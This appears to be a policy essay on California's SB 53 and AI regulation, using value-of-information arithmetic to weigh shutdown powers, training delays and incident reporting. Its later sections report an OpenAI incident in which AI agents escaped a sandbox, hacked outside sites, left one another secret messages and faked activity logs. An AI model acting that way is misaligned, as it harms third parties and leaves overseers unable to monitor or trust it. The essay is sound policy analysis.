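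A shutdown power is valuable because it makes deployment more reversible. It would work like the withdrawal in the two-period example, which raised the value of deploying now from 50 to 115. Critics of regulation could support it, since a state that can stop a model quickly has less reason to block its release. The withdrawal in the example avoided half of the loss, but a shutdown order to the developer might avoid almost none of it if the model had already copied itself elsewhere or if anyone could download it. The requirement that companies develop and verify their own shutdown procedures may matter as much as the state's authority to use them.

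The cap on recursive self-improvement is closer to a decision to wait, since it would apply before an irreversible step. Its value depends on what people learn while it is in force and on whether developers outside California's reach go ahead anyway. The state would also have to decide what counts as recursive self-improvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports a speed limit but describes self-improvement as a spectrum, in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The spectrum runs from using AI to write code that filters training data, which companies have done for years, to models building their successors without anyone understanding the process. A cap that covered everyday coding would be expensive, but one limited to the extreme case might come too late.

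### What a six-week delay buys

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and protect it better against theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to work that includes alignment. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

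Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a much smaller figure. The group's model implies the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research, so much of the progress can continue during the delay.

Both figures can be right. Six weeks is a long time to give up in a close race, and two or three days is almost nothing for a legislature that needs months to pass a law. But the delay could be useful if Anthropic fixes its security before the new model exists. If the model in the two-period example would yield 200 over two years, a six-week delay would lose about 11.5 of that. If the developer used the time to check for danger and never raised a false alarm, the delay would be worthwhile as long as the checks had at least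 about a 9 percent chance of catching a dangerous model. If the developer learned and fixed nothing, the 11.5 would be lost for no benefit.

A waiting period could slow progress more. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that, on generous assumptions, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If it kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress, the group estimates that the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate, comparing it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres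 an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Much of this disagreement is about how long the necessary learning will take. Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China, because the American lead is far too short. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. A few weeks' delay could help a lot if better security and another round of tests would remove much of the danger, but it makes little difference by itself if the important safety problems take ten years to solve.

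A company that waits alone also can't count on avoiding the whole loss, as it would in the two-period example. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the company gives up its yield and the disaster may happen anyway. Amodei hopes that responsible companies will shame or attract others into following them. Unlike a voluntary delay, a law could bind every developer within its reach, but a Californian or even an American law would still leave out developers in China.

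## The value of information as a case for transparency and incident reporting

Someone usually has to collect evidence about a danger, though in the examples of option value it arrived by itself. A law can require companies to collect it. The value of information from such a requirement is the expected gain from deciding after seeing the evidence rather than before, and it matters a great deal for a disclosure law like SB 53.

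### What a report is worth

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the next AI models are dangerous, in which case they will cause a loss of $1,000 million, roughly where SB 53's definition of a catastrophe begins. A strict rule costs $10 million and removes 80 percent of the loss. If the legislature decides now, the expected costs in millions are

no rule: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20

strict rule: 10 + 0.02 × 200 = 14

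so it should adopt the rule. If it could learn the truth first, it would adopt the rule only for dangerous models, at an expected cost of

0.02 × (10 + 200) = 4.2

The difference, 14 − 4.2 = 9.8, is the expected value of perfect information. In general, if a is the action and θ is the true state of the world,

value of perfect information = minₐ E[cost(a, θ)] − E[minₐ cost(a, θ)]

In the first term, the legislature picks one action for all possible states, and in the second, it picks the best action for each state. No real report on the question can be worth more than the difference between the two terms.

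Real reports contain mistakes. Say that developers' safety reports are alarming for 80 percent of dangerous models and for 10 percent of safe ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(alarm) = 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.114

P(dangerous | alarm) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 14 percent

P(dangerous | no alarm) = 0.004 / 0.886 ≈ 0.45 percent

The legislature should now adopt the rule after an alarm and do without it otherwise. Its expected cost is

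0.114 × 10 + 0.016 × 200 + 0.004 × 1,000 = 8.34

and the report is worth 14 − 8.34, or about 5.7. Written generally, with r for what the report contains,

value of a report = minₐ E[cost(a, θ)] − Σ P(r) × minₐ E[cost(a, θ) | r]

A reporting duty that costs less than $5.7 million therefore pays for itself even if it prevents no harm directly. The whole gain in this example comes from dropping the strict rule when there is no alarm, which saves $8.9 million on average but adds $3.2 million of damage from dangerous models that the reports miss. People who dislike strict regulation have as much reason to want such reports as people who favour it.

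### When a report is worth nothing

The strict rule pays for itself when the probability of danger, p, is above 1.25 percent (800p > 10). A report has value only if it can move the decision-maker's estimate across that threshold. A legislator who starts at 0.1 percent would rise to only 0.8 percent after an alarming report and would still reject the rule. One who starts at 10 percent would fall to 2.4 percent after a reassuring report and would still adopt it. The report is worthless to both of them. It has some value to anyone who starts between about 0.16 and 5.4 percent, and the most, $6.9 million, to someone who starts exactly at the threshold. Committed sceptics and very worried people can therefore both consider a reporting law pointless.

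Reports must also be accurate enough to change the legislature's decision. If false alarms stay at 10 percent and the legislature's initial estimate is 2 percent, reports must identify more than about 44 percent of dangerous models. Below that, a reassuring report is too weak to justify dropping the rule, so the legislature keeps it regardless of the result.

The report's value also depends on timing. If a quarter of the damage would happen before the legislature could act on an alarm, waiting for the report adds 0.016 × 800 × 0.25 = 3.2 to the expected loss, and the report's value falls from 5.7 to about 2.5. A report that comes after all the damage has no value for this decision, though it might help with the next one.

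Finally, the report has to reach someone with the power to act. If it has only an even chance of reaching the legislature before the vote, its value halves to 2.8, and if it stays in a file, it has no value. Meeting some of these conditions doesn't make up for failing another, so an accurate and timely report to an office with no authority has no value unless the office passes it on.

### The argument for producing evidence first

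After Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a working group of academics to suggest a better approach. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommends that the state "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their models, so they should design their own safety practices, but also disclose evidence that others can check. According to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the report's proposals include external testing and a public registry of AI incidents like those for aviation and medicines. One of the group's three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had also signed the 2024 statement in favour of evidence-based AI policy.

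State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, then rewrote SB 53 to follow the recommendations. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* quotes the working group as finding that the evidence on two dangers, loss of control and help for novices with weapons of mass destruction, had grown in the three months since its draft of March 2025. This supports the idea that waiting a short time for evidence can be worthwhile, provided someone is collecting it.

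The "evidence dilemma" that Singer and colleagues describe, whether to act early or wait, is the choice between 14 and 20 in the example. A reporting duty adds a third option at 8.34 plus the cost of the duty. They see SB 53 as a critical first step, but they want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. (Some contributors to their report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, as it discloses.)

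John Bailey's October 2026 report for AEI gives a different reason to start with transparency, which is that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. In the example, if the strict rule were so out of date that it removed only 40 percent of the loss, adopting it immediately would cost 22, which is worse than having no rule. But the incident report would still be worth about 5.3, because the legislature would use even this outdated rule after an alarm.

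Casper and colleagues go into more detail than either and list 15 objectives for laws that produce evidence. Most are duties to document such things as a model's intended uses, the developer's own risk assessments, independent assessments, security measures, computing power, or procedures for shutting a model down. Others include a government institute for AI, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting, and letting courts compare a company's paperwork with that of its competitors. In February 2025 they judged that the EU fully met nine of the 15 and partly met five more. The United States fully met one, by having an AI safety institute whose future was in doubt.

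SB 53 has since filled several of the gaps for California, covering risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, security measures, whistleblowers and a narrow class of incidents. It doesn't require developers to register models, report their computing power or hire independent assessors.

Casper and colleagues also expect documentation to change how companies behave. Lawyers often advise companies against writing down dangers, because a jury may later see an engineer's worried email. If every developer must keep records that courts and the public can examine, a company can no longer protect itself by staying ignorant, and it has a reason to be as careful as its peers. If this happens, it would be a direct benefit in addition to the value of information.

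### What developers must disclose

Under the statute's text, as AGORA reproduces it, a large frontier developer in California must do four main things:

- Publish a safety framework. It must describe the thresholds at which the company considers a model capable of catastrophe, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased models against theft, among other things. The company must review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days along with a justification.
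- Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, which summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders were involved.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
- Report any critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

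Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Wharton's *SB 53* reports a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, penalties would have reached 30 percent of the computing cost of training a model, or $30 million if that cost was $100 million.

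The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes loss of control over a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), but only if someone is killed or injured as a result. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The only near miss on the list is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

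The other jurisdictions have changed different parts of this design. New York allows 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois's yearly audits should make companies' disclosures more accurate. A July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly describes a version of SB 53 that also included yearly audits, but the final law does not include them.

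Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code gives signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories also give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed risk report on each model, whereas California receives no unredacted version of what companies publish. The EU therefore does better than California at getting information to an authority that can act on it, but worse at getting it to the public.

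### SB 53's first year

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but its reporting duty did not apply to the best-known incident of the year, OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Nobody had been hurt, which ruled out most of the law's definition of a reportable incident. The law also excludes deception by a model during safety evaluations, but only in tests designed to bring it out. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is too broad when it says that the law excludes this kind of evaluation.

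About two weeks after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving the developer's monitoring, so the hack may have been closer to the threshold than the official thought. The state would still have had to decide whether the hack showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't define "materially increased."

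With a threshold this high, a lack of reports carries almost no information. Suppose dangerous models have a 5 percent chance of causing a reportable incident in a year, and safe ones have a 1 percent chance. A year without reports lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 2 percent to 1.92 percent. A report raises it to about 9 percent. The legislature in the example would adopt the strict rule in both cases, so this reporting duty would be worth nothing to it.

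The deadline also has a weakness, because it starts only when the developer discovers the incident. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Most of the other cases OpenAI has disclosed came to light months after they happened. A shorter deadline, like New York's, would not shorten this delay. OpenAI's proposal might help more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation.

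Outsiders have struggled to find out whether companies obey the law at all. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this problem. The law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts.

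The published frameworks have been of some use. Fortune (2026) reported that in February a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk, which required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. The watchdog could make its accusation only because the framework was public, though the vague wording allowed OpenAI to respond as it did.

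Vagueness is a wider problem. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. If a company promises extra safeguards for models that provide "significant" help to terrorists, it can decide later what "significant" means. Others could check whether it kept a promise to add those safeguards when novices with the model complete twice as many steps of a test as novices without it. METR (2025) has published a template framework, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53, with example wording and blanks to fill in. METR warns that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, which suggests that a company could get a long way towards compliance without being safe.

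SB 53 also lets companies weaken their promises if they publish the change and a justification. KQED reports that, according to the institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain red lines. A disclosure law makes such changes visible but doesn't prevent them.

California has published no incident data so far. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has a portal for confidential reports, which the law exempts from public records requests. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor summaries of anonymised, aggregated information. If the first summary contains few or no incidents, that will mostly reflect how the law defines an incident.

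Information about incidents did change decisions in 2026, but most of it came from outside SB 53's reporting system. Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked, OpenAI admitted responsibility, METR and Redwood investigated, and Reuters uncovered the incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. In September, amid alarm about such cases, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His published recommendations followed in November. Information about incidents evidently moved a governor whose earlier decision had been close, which supports the general argument that incident reports can be valuable but gives much less support to SB 53's version of incident reporting.

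Voluntary disclosure is an unreliable substitute for mandatory reporting. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access to only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards and response had worked. When KQED wrote in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment. Meta did so later, so other companies' earlier silence was little evidence that their models had stayed contained. California makes companies reveal when hackers steal personal data, but no law makes them tell the public when their own model hacks someone else.

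### Disclosure in other industries

Economists have measured the effects of disclosure rules in industries where harm is frequent enough to count. Since 2010, companies that report to America's financial regulator have had to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. In a 2017 paper, Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these companies' mines with other companies' mines and estimated that the rule reduced safety citations by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9 percent. The records had already been public on a government website. Adding them to a document that investors read was apparently enough to change how companies ran their mines, which is good evidence that it matters who receives a report.

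Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied a rule that made larger water suppliers in Massachusetts mail their customers a yearly report on contaminants. They estimated in 2008 that the rule cut violations of drinking-water standards by 30 to 44 percent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

A third case is less encouraging. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by 20 percent, and the result became a standard example of successful disclosure. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues traced the apparent benefit to a salmonella outbreak that had raised illness in southern California before the grades were introduced. They found no sign that the grades had made people healthier. As with the GDPR, the estimate depended on the comparison group.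 American laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches don't seem to have reduced breaches either.

The successful rules rely on comparable numbers, which SB 53 lacks. Inspectors or laboratories produce the figures on a mine's citations and a water supplier's violations in a standard way, so an investor or a customer can see at once that one company is worse than another. AI companies' safety frameworks are long documents that use different terms and thresholds. The evidence from mines and water therefore supports publishing standard, comparable figures, such as incidents per million hours of use, more than it supports publishing more frameworks.

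### Costs, leaks and false comfort

Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) that bills like those in California and New York require complex and expensive administrative processes, and that they impose costs beyond the state's borders that far outweigh the local benefits. The value of information provides a test of this objection, because a reporting duty is worth imposing only if it costs less than the information is worth. If ten developers each spent $1 million a year on compliance, the $10 million total would exceed the $5.7 million that the report is worth in the example, and the duty would be a mistake. If the possible loss and the cost of the strict rule were both ten times larger, the report would be worth $57 million, and the same duty would be well worth its cost. But the benefits also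 cross state borders, since Congress or the European Commission can use what a company publishes in California.

The major developers were already publishing frameworks, so SB 53 adds less cost and less information than it would have if they had published none. It still adds some information, since the California legislature found that not all developers reported consistently enough.

Monitoring would cost much more than paperwork. OpenAI says that tighter security for training and testing its models has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes an executive who doubts that smaller competitors could absorb such costs, and notes that OpenAI's request may help it keep its lead. These are fair reasons to suspect OpenAI's motives and to be careful about which companies a monitoring rule covers. But if companies must report what they discover and have no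 duty to monitor, the cheapest way to comply is to discover less, so the rule rewards the ignorance that Casper and colleagues wanted to end.

Disclosure can also create danger. A detailed account of how a model got past its safeguards might help someone repeat it, and a state office that holds every developer's confidential risk summaries is an attractive target for spies. In the example, the report would lose all its value if publishing it raised the probability of disaster from 2 percent to about 3.5 percent. That would be a large increase, and SB 53 guards against it with redactions and limits on who in the state may see the summaries. However, every redaction leaves outsiders with less to check.

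Some reports will go unread. Brookings' *Transparency is essential*, which is about social media, argues that disclosure rules need a dedicated regulator that can define them, fine companies and obtain injunctions. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, the attorney general enforces the law, and only the legislature can change it. The state can still act, and the attorney general opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack even though the company had no duty to report it. But no single office has both the information and the authority to demand a change.

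Congress could also remove the state duties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, analyses the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting with federal ones. One national standard might well produce better data than several state ones, but the post objects that if a court struck down the federal duties, the ban on state duties would remain and there would be no reports at all. It adds that the evidence may become harder to obtain over time, because training a model against the misbehaviour that developers detect tends to leave the misbehaviour they don't detect. If so, a year of incident reports now may be worth more than a year of reports later.

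The most troubling objection is that information may become a substitute for action. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that it might give the public "a false sense of security", and a law that only requires disclosure could do the same. In theory, free information can never hurt a decision-maker who uses it well. But suppose the legislature in the example passes a reporting law instead of the strict rule, promising to adopt the rule if the reports are alarming, and then follows through only some of the time. Each alarm it acts on saves money on average, and acting on all of them would save

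0.016 × 800 − 0.114 × 10 = 11.66

If the legislature acts on a share s of the alarms, its expected cost is 20 − 11.66s. This is below the strict rule's 14 only if s is above about 51 percent, so a legislature that ignores half of its alarms would have done slightly better to adopt the strict rule at once.

One remedy is to decide on the response in advance. For example, a law could require independent testing after a certain kind of incident, before the developer may release its next model. This would make inaction harder, but it would also give developers a stronger reason not to report incidents, so it would work best together with audits like those Illinois will require.
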